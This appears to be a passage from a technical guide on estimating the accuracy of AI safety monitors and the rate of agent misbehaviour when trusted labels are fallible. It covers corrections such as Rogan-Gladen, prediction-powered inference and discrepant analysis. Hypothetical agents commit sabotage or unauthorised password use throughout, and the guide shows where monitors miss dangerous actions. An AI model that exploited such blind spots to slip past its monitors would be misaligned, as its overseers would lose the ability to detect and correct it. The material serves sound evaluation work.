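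Staquet's correction can also give impossible results, especially when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied it to two fluorescence devices for finding tooth decay, with visual inspection as the reference. For deep decay, which the inspection found in about 5% of teeth, the corrected sensitivities were 104% and 109%. For early decay, which the inspection found in 92%, the estimated prevalence was 120%, and one device's specificity fell from 81% to 4% after correction. In simulations with a prevalence of 1% or 2%, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions, because random variation sometimes brought the correction's denominator very close to zero.

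Monitors often operate at such low prevalences, where small errors in the estimate of the reviewer's specificity also change the correction a lot. An evaluator who put the reviewer's specificity at 99.6% instead of 99.5% would calculate a corrected sensitivity of 66% for the monitor, and one who put it at 99.4% would calculate 103%. Estimating the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take trusted labels for about 19,000 harmless transcripts, and an evaluator with that many trusted labels might not need the fallible reviewer.

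Dependence can also produce a corrected value that looks plausible but is wrong. Suppose the monitor flags 10%, instead of 1%, of the harmless transcripts that the reviewer wrongly marks, while its overall error rates stay the same. The corrected sensitivity is then 90%, which is ten points too high. In the 2021 simulations, all the corrections performed poorly when the errors were clearly correlated. Dependence may be present even when the corrected value is possible. Impossible values can also arise by chance, so they do not establish dependence.

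### Estimating prevalence from the number of flags

The same subtraction can turn a monitor's flags into an estimate of how often agents misbehave. The share of cases flagged equals the false alarm rate plus J × prevalence, so

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / J.

Rogan and Gladen proposed this estimator for medical screening in 1978. For the example monitor, (1.395% − 1%) / 0.79 gives the true prevalence of 0.5%.

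In practice, evaluators must estimate the monitor's error rates from a calibration set, a collection of cases with trusted labels. With p for prevalence, q for the share flagged, S for sensitivity and F for the false alarm rate, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + p² × S(1 − S)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of transcripts the monitor has judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and misbehaving cases in the calibration set. The J² appears because dividing by a small J magnifies any random error. Halving J quadruples the variance if the numerator stays the same.

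Running the monitor on more transcripts reduces only the q(1 − q)/n term. If the calibration set has 1,000 harmless and 100 misbehaving transcripts, the standard error of the prevalence estimate is 0.4 percentage points even with 100,000 monitored transcripts. A 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.5% would run from below zero to about 1.3%. Nearly all this uncertainty comes from estimating the false alarm rate. With 20,000 harmless transcripts in the calibration set, the interval would be about 0.3% to 0.7%.

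Interest in the method has revived because researchers now use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and often report the share of answers a judge accepts as the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen estimator to this problem in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, its acceptance rate overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

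The correction makes estimates less precise. Lee and colleagues also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The corrected intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this data was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

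A related method tests whether misbehaviour is below a chosen limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into a maximum flag rate, then lower this maximum to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. A developer might want to show that fewer than 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, with a 5% risk of wrongly concluding this. If the example monitor's error rates were known exactly, it could flag at most 1.72% of the 100,000 transcripts. With rates estimated from the calibration set of 1,100, the maximum would be 1.27%. The monitor flags 1.395%, so the agents would fail the test even though their true misbehaviour rate is half the limit. Feng and colleagues also found that every practical method they simulated was less likely to certify a safe model than a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

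### Correcting a cheap estimate with trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge's verdicts on many cases to get a precise but biased estimate, then measures the bias on a small random sample with trusted labels. It does not require estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose trusted reviewers label 2,000 random transcripts and find misbehaviour in 12 (0.6%), while the monitor flagged 32 of the same 2,000 (1.6%). The monitor's flag rate in this sample is one percentage point higher than the true rate. Subtracting that difference from the monitor's overall flag rate of 1.395% gives an estimated prevalence of about 0.4%.

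A refinement called PPI++ gives the monitor only as much weight as it deserves. It begins with the 0.6% from the trusted labels and adds a fraction of the difference between the overall and sample flag rates:

estimate = 0.6% + λ × (1.395% − 1.6%).

The best λ is about 0.29 here, because a flagged transcript is 29 percentage points more likely to contain misbehaviour than an unflagged one. The sample happened to contain slightly too many flagged transcripts, so the estimate falls to 0.54%. If the monitor carried no information, λ would be zero and the method would use only the trusted labels.

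Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as possible without further assumptions. Their variance formulas give the following results for the example monitor, assuming it has judged a very large number of transcripts and the trusted labels come from a random sample.

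| Method | Trusted labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---:|
| Trusted labels only | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.77 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.4 |

With Rogan-Gladen, the evaluator would need more than three times as many labels as with no monitor. The method uses the labelled cases only to estimate the monitor's error rates, and ignores the direct estimate of prevalence that a random sample provides.

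Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on Chatbot Arena votes. With about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of chatbots, the 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they gave almost no information about which chatbot people preferred. Those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

Rogan-Gladen has an important advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled cases have a different mix from the population of interest. Prediction-powered inference needs the mixes to match because the judge's average bias depends on the mix. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with fixed error rates and changed the share of correct answers in the calibration set, prediction-powered inference became biased, but Rogan-Gladen did not. An evaluator could therefore use Rogan-Gladen with a calibration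 set that contained far more misbehaviour than real transcripts do, as long as the monitor had the same sensitivity and specificity on both. That is a strong condition, since Claude Code's monitor missed a much larger share of real dangerous actions than of artificial ones.

### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can use its verdicts to reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This is true however many cases the judge evaluates.

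The proof first shows that, even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It then shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, so the multiplier cannot exceed two.

The theorem applies to monitors because it covers tests in which each response is either safe or unsafe. A monitor is "no more accurate" than the agent if its verdicts are wrong at least as often as the agent misbehaves. The agents in the example behave harmlessly in 99.5% of transcripts and the monitor is right about 98.9%, so the limit applies. The monitor's saving is only 23%, as the table shows. A monitor that caught all 500 cases and raised only 500 false alarms would be right 99.5% of the time and would save almost exactly half. Few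 monitors are likely to make fewer mistakes than this when misbehaviour is so rare.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The possible savings exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B, and were often much smaller. A judge that reports probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can do somewhat better, but a similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference.

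The theorem assumes that evaluators choose cases for labelling uniformly at random, so it does not rule out larger savings from labelling more of the suspicious ones. It also does not apply if judging is much easier than the task, because the judge could then be more accurate than the model. It concerns how often a model succeeds or an agent misbehaves, not how useful a monitor is for stopping individual actions.

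The problem persists with more recent models. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With a correction like Rogan-Gladen, the judge reduced the need for human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which also includes images, it did so in none. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but the evaluation would have needed four times as many human labels as one without a judge. Even these results are optimistic, because they assume evaluators can get the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers without paying to find them.

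### When error rates differ between models

Developers may have to measure a monitor's error rates again for each new agent, because a judge's accuracy can depend on which model's output it is reading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with MMLU-Pro questions answered by two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

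On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, barely better than chance. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler then estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct both models' scores.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
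| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected scores ranked the models in the wrong order. With shared calibration, the correction divides the difference between the scores by J, so it widened the gap from 13 points to 33, still in the wrong direction. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference between them, and its interval did not contain the true value.

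Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This would have given a clear warning in biology. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but shared calibration still produced a false result. The corrected estimate put Gemma nine points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, although the two models were almost equally accurate. A difference in J that is too small to detect can still matter when the models are close in accuracy.

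For monitors, the main danger is a change in the false alarm rate. Suppose a developer replaces an agent with one that misbehaves equally often, in 0.5% of transcripts, but writes in a way that raises the monitor's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%. If the developer keeps the old calibration, the Rogan-Gladen estimate rises to 1.13%, so misbehaviour appears to have more than doubled when only the false alarm rate has changed. A small set of trusted labels from the new agent's harmless transcripts could reveal a large change in the false alarm rate, but detecting a change of half a percentage point would take thousands of labels.

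### Errors in the trusted labels

These methods all treat the calibration labels as correct, but the labels usually come from people, who make mistakes. Choi and colleagues extend the corrections to fallible human labels in an appendix. Evaluators who ignore human error estimate how often the judge agrees with people rather than how often it is right.

The extension uses the same algebra as Staquet's correction. For a monitor, let x be the share of all transcripts that are hits and y the share that are false alarms. Using the example reviewer's error rates, the two possible outcomes for a flagged transcript are

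both the monitor and the reviewer mark it: 0.90x + 0.005y = 0.365%

only the monitor marks it: 0.10x + 0.995y = 1.030%.

Solving these gives x = 0.4% and y = 0.995%, which match the 400 hits and 995 false alarms in the original table. The equations hold only if the monitor's errors and the reviewer's errors are conditionally independent.

Evaluators still need the reviewer's own error rates, which they could estimate from cases that experts have examined more thoroughly. The number of these cases limits how precisely evaluators can estimate prevalence. Suppose experts settle the status of 1,000 harmless and 100 misbehaving transcripts to check the reviewer's labels against. Even if the reviewer then labelled an unlimited number of transcripts, the 95% interval for a true prevalence of 0.5% would run from about zero to 1%.

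If nobody knows the reviewer's error rates, one label per transcript is not enough to determine prevalence. The reviewer's 947.5 positives could come from about 1,053 transcripts containing misbehaviour, if the reviewer catches 90% of them and never flags a harmless transcript. All the positives could also be false, if the reviewer wrongly flags just under 1% of harmless transcripts. Choi and colleagues conclude that evaluators in this position need repeated labels, expert rulings or further assumptions.

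## Combining several labels and rechecking disagreements

Repeated labels help if evaluators can turn them into a reference that is more accurate than a single reviewer's label. They can combine the labels by a fixed rule, ask a panel to agree on one, or bring in a third judge only when the monitor and the reviewer disagree. The last option takes the least work, but it usually makes the monitor look better than it is.

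### Either, both and majority rules

In medicine, a reference built from several tests by a fixed rule is a composite reference standard. Under an "either" rule, a transcript counts as misbehaviour if at least one of two reviewers marks it. Under a "both" rule, it counts only if both do. Let S₁ and S₂ be the reviewers' sensitivities and C₁ and C₂ their specificities. If their errors are conditionally independent, then

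| Rule | Combined sensitivity | Combined specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) | C₁ × C₂ |
| Both | S₁ × S₂ | 1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂) |

If three reviewers each have sensitivity S, their majority vote has sensitivity S³ + 3S²(1 − S). Replacing S with the reviewers' shared specificity gives the specificity of the vote.

Suppose each reviewer is as accurate as the one in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. Also suppose that the monitor's true sensitivity is still 80% and that its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors.

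| Reference | Misbehaviour marked (of 500) | Harmless transcripts marked (of 99,500) | Monitor's measured sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 450 | 498 | 38.5% |
| Either of two | 495 | 993 | 27.3% |
| Both of two | 405 | 2 | 79.5% |
| Majority of three | 486 | 7 | 78.8% |

The "either" rule finds 45 more cases of misbehaviour than one reviewer does, but it also adds 495 false positives, and the monitor is wrongly counted as missing nearly all of them. With five reviewers, the monitor's measured sensitivity would fall to 14%. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) warns that in medicine, too, adding tests to a composite can make it less accurate, and that the estimates change with prevalence, so they may not be comparable across studies. If a tenth of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, the monitor's measured sensitivity under the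 "either" rule would be 73% instead of 27%.

Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show that an "either" composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only when every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of those of the test under evaluation. When misbehaviour is rare, near-perfect specificity does not guarantee an improvement. In the example, the "either" rule did worse than a single reviewer even though each reviewer's specificity was 99.5%. A composite can still help at low prevalence if its false-positive rate is much lower than the 0.5% this implies for each reviewer. Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, simulated tuberculosis screening with an "either" composite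 of two laboratory tests. The composite reduced bias only when fewer than 3% of people had the disease. Its main fault was probably missed cases, since such tests rarely give false positives, and missed cases matter more as disease becomes more common.

When a test shares errors with part of a composite, comparing the two can hide the composite's faults. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a test that catches 80% of cases appears to catch only 52.5% when measured against a composite of two other tests. If the test's errors are strongly correlated with those of one component, the estimate rises to 75.4%. It is closer to the true figure only because the upward bias from the correlated errors partly cancels the downward bias from the composite's faults.

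The "both" and majority rules look excellent in the table because independent reviewers almost never mark the same harmless transcript. Real reviewers might do so if, for example, an agent's authorised clean-up looks like sabotage to anyone who hasn't seen the user's earlier request. If each reviewer repeated half of the other's false positives, the "both" rule would leave 249 of them, and the monitor's measured sensitivity would be 50%. The rule can also make measured sensitivity too high, because it keeps the cases that were obvious to both reviewers. A monitor that caught 90% of those 405 cases and 37% of the other 95 would have a true sensitivity of 80% but a measured sensitivity of almost 90%.

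*Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* used a majority vote to compare four tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea. The researchers scored each test against the other three and counted a specimen as infected if at least two of those three were positive. Evaluators could compare four monitors in this way, but if three of them came from the same developer and overlooked the same misbehaviour, the fourth monitor's correct flags would count as false alarms.

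### Expert panels

A panel can discuss a case before deciding, which helps when the answer depends on context, such as what a user had authorised. But one persuasive member can sway the others, and the panel's accuracy depends on its procedure. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed medical studies that used panels and found that methods varied substantially and that many aspects of the procedure were unclear or unreported.

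Panel members should not know the monitor's verdict when they decide, because otherwise the monitor helps to determine the labels used to score it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends constructing a new reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens.

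### How discrepant analysis works

Discrepant analysis, also known as discrepant resolution, breaks this rule. The monitor and the reviewer both judge every transcript, and the evaluator sends only their disagreements to a third judge, whose verdict becomes the final label. Where the monitor and the reviewer agreed, their verdict is the final label. The evaluator then recalculates sensitivity and specificity using the final labels.

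Rechecking only the disagreements saves a great deal of work. In the earlier example with independent errors, the third judge would read about 1,600 of the 100,000 transcripts. If that judge were always right, the monitor's measured sensitivity would rise from 38.5% to 81.8%, close to the true 80%.

The result is worse if the monitor and the reviewer make the same mistakes. In the next table, the monitor also misses all 50 cases that the reviewer misses, and the third judge is again perfect.

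| Verdicts | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Final label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both flag | 400 | 5 | Misbehaviour, unchecked |
| Only the monitor flags | 0 | 990 | Third judge decides |
| Only the reviewer flags | 50 | 492.5 | Third judge decides |
| Neither flags | 50 | 98,012.5 | Harmless, unchecked |

The third judge never sees the 50 shared misses, so they count as correct passes. The five shared false alarms count as hits. The monitor's measured sensitivity is therefore 405 / 455, or 89%.

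A third judge can raise the monitor's measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. Let a be the number of transcripts that both flag, b the number that only the monitor flags, c the number that only the reviewer flags and d the number that neither flags. If the third judge sides with the monitor on x of the b transcripts and y of the c transcripts, then

sensitivity changes from a / (a + c) to (a + x) / (a + x + c − y)

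specificity changes from d / (b + d) to (d + y) / (b − x + d + y).

Neither x nor y can be negative, so neither measure can fall. When the third judge sides with the reviewer, the label doesn't change. Only rechecking the agreements could reveal cases where the monitor seemed right but was wrong.

*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) illustrates this with 324 specimens from clinics in China and Taiwan. Researchers wanted to evaluate an antigen test for chlamydia by comparing it with cell culture and PCR (which detects the bacterium's DNA). The antigen test and culture were both positive for 20 specimens and both negative for 294. The antigen test was positive and culture negative for seven, and the reverse was true for three.

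| Reference | Calculation | Antigen test's sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Culture alone | 20 / 23 | 87.0% |
| Discrepant analysis, with PCR as third judge | 24 / 26 | 92.3% |
| Composite: culture or PCR positive | 24 / 29 | 82.8% |

Discrepant analysis used PCR only on the ten specimens on which the two tests disagreed. The composite also required PCR on the 294 specimens that both tests had called negative, and two of these were positive. The composite would have put the sensitivity at 88.9% if none of them had been positive, and at 66.7% if nine had been.

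### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Researchers had used discrepant analysis since at least 1984, and it became popular for evaluating DNA-based tests for infections. These tests often found infections that culture had missed, so a comparison with culture alone counted some of their correct results as false alarms, and it seemed fair to recheck those apparent false alarms.

Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the method overestimates sensitivity and specificity even when the third test is perfect, for the reason shown in the table of shared misses. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward and depends on the accuracy of all three tests and the share of abnormal specimens. A low share especially affects the bias in sensitivity and positive predictive value.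 An imperfect third judge can make the estimate too low, for instance by repeating the reviewer's false positives.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, partly defended discrepant analysis for DNA-based chlamydia tests. They concluded that its specificity estimates had only a small bias, generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. They were much less confident about its sensitivity estimates, which depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

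The version they studied rechecks only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on the reference. In the monitor example, with independent errors and a perfect third judge, this method would give a sensitivity of 82% if the reviewer never marked a harmless transcript as misbehaviour. If the reviewer's specificity were 99.5%, it would give 41%, because nobody would recheck the reviewer's false positives and they would count as misbehaviour the monitor had missed.

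Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the defence of the specificity estimates and argued that the method was unscientific as well as biased, because a new test should never help to determine the true disease status. This is a good reason to distrust the resulting figures, but Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that either the original or the rechecked estimate may be closer to the truth. In the monitor example, the rechecked figure of 82% or 89% is far closer than the original one of about 40%. But an evaluator could not tell how much bias remained, because that depends on errors in transcripts that nobody rechecked.

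The defence is also of limited use for monitors, because even a single fallible reviewer measured specificity well in the example, and discrepant analysis is least reliable for the miss rate.

Later reviewers of the methods mostly agreed with the critics. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because it is biased. Some researchers still use it. In 2023, *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* reported disagreements between a new test for sexually transmitted infections and older tests in 53 of 313 specimens. The researchers used a third PCR test to settle 52 of these, and its result matched the new test's in 34. They reused the earlier DNA preparation, so a fault in it could have caused errors in more than one test. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for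 detecting pathogens*, a review of tests for stomach infections, found that four of ten studies had rechecked disagreements, but with tests that were not independent enough of the ones being compared.

### When a second model settles disagreements

AI evaluators are also tempted to recheck only the disagreements, because there are few of them and they seem to contain the mistakes. When Smith and colleagues checked MASK's honesty labels by hand, they looked at cases where a model disagreed with the benchmark's rule, and often sided with the model. This showed that some of the rule's labels were wrong, but it could not give an error rate for the rule or the model, because both might have been wrong where they agreed.

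If the third judge is another model, its errors can resemble the monitor's. Alonzo and Pepe considered this problem, a third test that shares errors with the new one, particularly worrying. Suppose the monitor's and the reviewer's errors are independent, but the third judge repeats half of the monitor's errors on the disputed transcripts and makes no others. The monitor's measured sensitivity would be 95%, and 65% of its flags would appear correct, when only 29% are. If the third judge always agreed with the monitor, as a second copy of the same model might, the monitor would appear perfect.

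The third judge may also repeat the monitor's errors because it has read the monitor's explanation, or because both models saw the same incomplete transcript. Apollo's multi-stage process for labelling severity at least avoids selective rechecking, since models reviewed the scores of every transcript.

### Rechecking agreements as well

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements. The FDA recommends this design when a trusted reference is too expensive to use on everyone, but warns that the ordinary formulas for sensitivity and specificity would give biased results. The evaluator has to adjust for the different shares of agreements and disagreements that were rechecked.

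Hawkins and colleagues show how. For each of the four combinations of verdicts,

estimated misbehaviour = number of transcripts × share of rechecked transcripts that contain misbehaviour.

The monitor's sensitivity is the estimated misbehaviour in the two groups it flagged, divided by the total for all four. The method does not assume that the monitor's and the reviewer's errors are independent.

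In their invented example, a new test and a reference test judge 3,000 specimens, and a perfect third test rechecks 200 from each group.

| New test / reference test | Specimens | Infected among 200 rechecked | Estimated infected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive / positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive / negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative / positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative / negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

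The new test's sensitivity is 1,950 / 2,040, or 95.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. It would have been 90% if measured against the reference test alone. They calculated that comparing the new test directly with the third test would have needed about 1,450 specimens, instead of 800, for the same precision.

Monitors are harder to check because misbehaviour is much rarer. In the earlier table of shared errors, an evaluator could easily recheck all 405 transcripts that both the monitor and the reviewer flagged. But the 50 cases of misbehaviour that both missed are among the 98,062 transcripts that neither flagged. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain no misses about 60% of the time. With no misses, the evaluator would estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 89%, although the sample would also be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 54%. Finding a single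 miss would reduce the estimate to 73%. To estimate the sensitivity to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the evaluator would have to recheck about 16,000 of the transcripts that neither flagged.

The third judge must also be very accurate. Rechecking a random sample estimates the score the monitor would get if the third judge labelled every transcript, so the judge's errors affect the estimate. If the third judge were only as accurate as the original reviewer, and made independent errors, the monitor's measured sensitivity would go back to 38.5%. The FDA recommends that researchers without a trusted reference call such a figure "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

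## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Evaluators who have no trusted labels can still learn from how often several fallible detectors agree. A latent class model treats each transcript's true status as unobserved, or "latent", and uses only the detectors' verdicts to estimate the prevalence of misbehaviour together with each detector's error rates. This requires strong assumptions, above all conditional independence, and evaluators often cannot confirm those assumptions from the verdicts.

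### Modelling patterns of verdicts

Suppose three detectors judge all 100,000 transcripts in the earlier example, 500 of which contain misbehaviour. A is the monitor (80% sensitivity, 99% specificity), B is the less accurate second detector (60% and 98%), and C is the reviewer (90% and 99.5%). Each transcript receives one of eight possible combinations of verdicts.

Under conditional independence, the probability of a pattern is a sum of two parts, one for each possible true status. With S for sensitivity and F for false alarm rate, the probability that A and C flag a transcript and B passes it is

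p × S_A × (1 − S_B) × S_C + (1 − p) × F_A × (1 − F_B) × F_C.

The part before the plus sign covers misbehaving transcripts, and the part after it covers harmless ones. Multiplying by 100,000 gives the expected counts.

| Flagged by | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total | Share that is misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B and C | 216 | 0.1 | 216.1 | 99.95% |
| A and B | 24 | 19.8 | 43.8 | 55% |
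| A and C | 144 | 4.9 | 148.9 | 97% |
| B and C | 54 | 9.9 | 63.9 | 85% |
| A only | 16 | 970.2 | 986.2 | 1.6% |
| B only | 6 | 1,960.2 | 1,966.2 | 0.3% |
| C only | 36 | 482.7 | 518.7 | 6.9% |
| None | 4 | 96,052.2 | 96,056.2 | 0.004% |

An evaluator sees only the totals. To fit the model, the evaluator searches for the prevalence, the three sensitivities and the three false alarm rates that make those totals most probable. The fitted values also give the last column, the probability that a transcript with a given pattern contains misbehaviour.

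The model sorts transcripts into two groups, which may not correspond to misbehaviour and harmless behaviour. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) stresses the assumption that all the tests respond to the same underlying state. If A and B flag any use of a password and C flags only unauthorised use, one of the groups may be closer to "used a password" than to "misbehaved".

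### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

If evaluators knew the error rates, they could work out how likely each transcript was to contain misbehaviour. If they knew which transcripts contained misbehaviour, they could calculate the error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, got round this circularity by alternating between the two calculations. They were working on medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. For monitors, the steps are:

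1. Guess the status of each transcript, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each transcript contains misbehaviour.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting a transcript with a probability of 55% as 0.55 of a misbehaving transcript and 0.45 of a harmless one.
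5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the rates stop changing.

In the example, a majority vote marks 473 transcripts as misbehaviour. Measured against those labels, the monitor has a sensitivity of 86.5%, which is too high because the monitor took part in the vote. Only A and B flagged 44 of these transcripts, but the vote treats all 44 as certain misbehaviour. Step 3 lowers the probability that each is misbehaviour to about 57%, because C rarely misses misbehaviour and did not flag them. The monitor's estimated sensitivity falls to 84.1% after one round and 82.7% after two, and eventually settles at the true 80%.

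Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". No round makes the fit worse, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, note that it may not reach the best fit in a limited number of rounds. Evaluators can guard against this by starting from several different guesses and comparing the results.

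### Counting equations and unknowns

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Otherwise, several values fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of that kind does not help to choose between them.

Suppose two other detectors, X and Y, judge 10,000 transcripts. Both flag 1,715, X alone flags 1,035, Y alone flags 1,085, and neither flags 6,165. As with the monitor and one reviewer, these counts give only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns, and this time the evaluator knows none of the error rates. Each row of the next table reproduces all four counts exactly.

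| Prevalence | X's sensitivity | X's specificity | Y's sensitivity | Y's specificity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28% | 61% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 80% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| 25% | 95% | 95% | 70% | 86% |
| 27.5% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 85% |

X's sensitivity could be anything from 61%, if Y never errs, to 100%, if X never errs. The range would be just as wide with a million transcripts in the same proportions.

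Software may still produce estimates for a two-test model, but they can depend on the starting values. This happened in *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, where researchers fitted such a model to 93 samples from foot wounds, so they did not interpret the estimates. Adding a third test, the Gram stain, gave a usable model, which estimated the sensitivity of PCR at 100%. With so few samples, that estimate does not mean that PCR never misses an infection.

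*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a general way to count the observed quantities and the unknowns. R detectors can produce 2^R patterns of verdicts, so each population provides 2^R − 1 independent pattern frequencies. If each detector has the same error rates in all S populations, the unknowns are two error rates per detector and one prevalence per population, or 2R + S in total.

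| Design | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two detectors, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three detectors, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two detectors, two populations, same accuracy in both | 6 | 6 |
| Two detectors, two populations, different accuracy in each | 6 | 10 |

An evaluator with two detectors therefore needs either a third detector or another population in which both are equally accurate.

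### Three detectors in one population

The calculation for three detectors uses covariance, which measures how much more often two detectors flag the same transcript than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. In the earlier example, A flags 1.395% of the 100,000 transcripts and B flags 2.29%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag the same 32 transcripts. They actually both flag 260. Dividing the excess of 228 by 100,000 gives a covariance of 0.00228.

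Let D be one for a misbehaving transcript and zero for a harmless one. A flags a transcript with probability F_A + J_A × D, where J_A is A's Youden's J, and the same holds for B. If their errors are conditionally independent, their verdicts vary together only because both depend on D. Therefore

Cov(A,B) = J_A × J_B × Var(D) = p(1 − p) × J_A × J_B.

The same formula holds for the other two pairs, so

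Cov(A,C) / Cov(B,C) = J_A / J_B.

This ratio shows how informative A is relative to B. In the example it is 0.00352 / 0.00258, or 1.36, which matches 0.79 / 0.58. Combining all three covariances removes the other detectors:

Cov(A,B) × Cov(A,C) / Cov(B,C) = p(1 − p) × J_A².

Here the result is 0.0031. To separate J_A from the prevalence, the evaluator needs one more equation, which comes from how all three verdicts vary together. If a, b and c are the detectors' flag rates, the average of (A − a)(B − b)(C − c) equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J_A × J_B × J_C. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels the Js and leaves

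(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)).

In the example this is 14.04, which gives a prevalence of 0.5% if the detectors are better than chance. J_A is then √(0.0031 / 0.004975), or 0.79. The monitor's flag rate equals F_A + J_A × p, so its false alarm rate must be 1% and its sensitivity 80%.

### Two detectors in two populations

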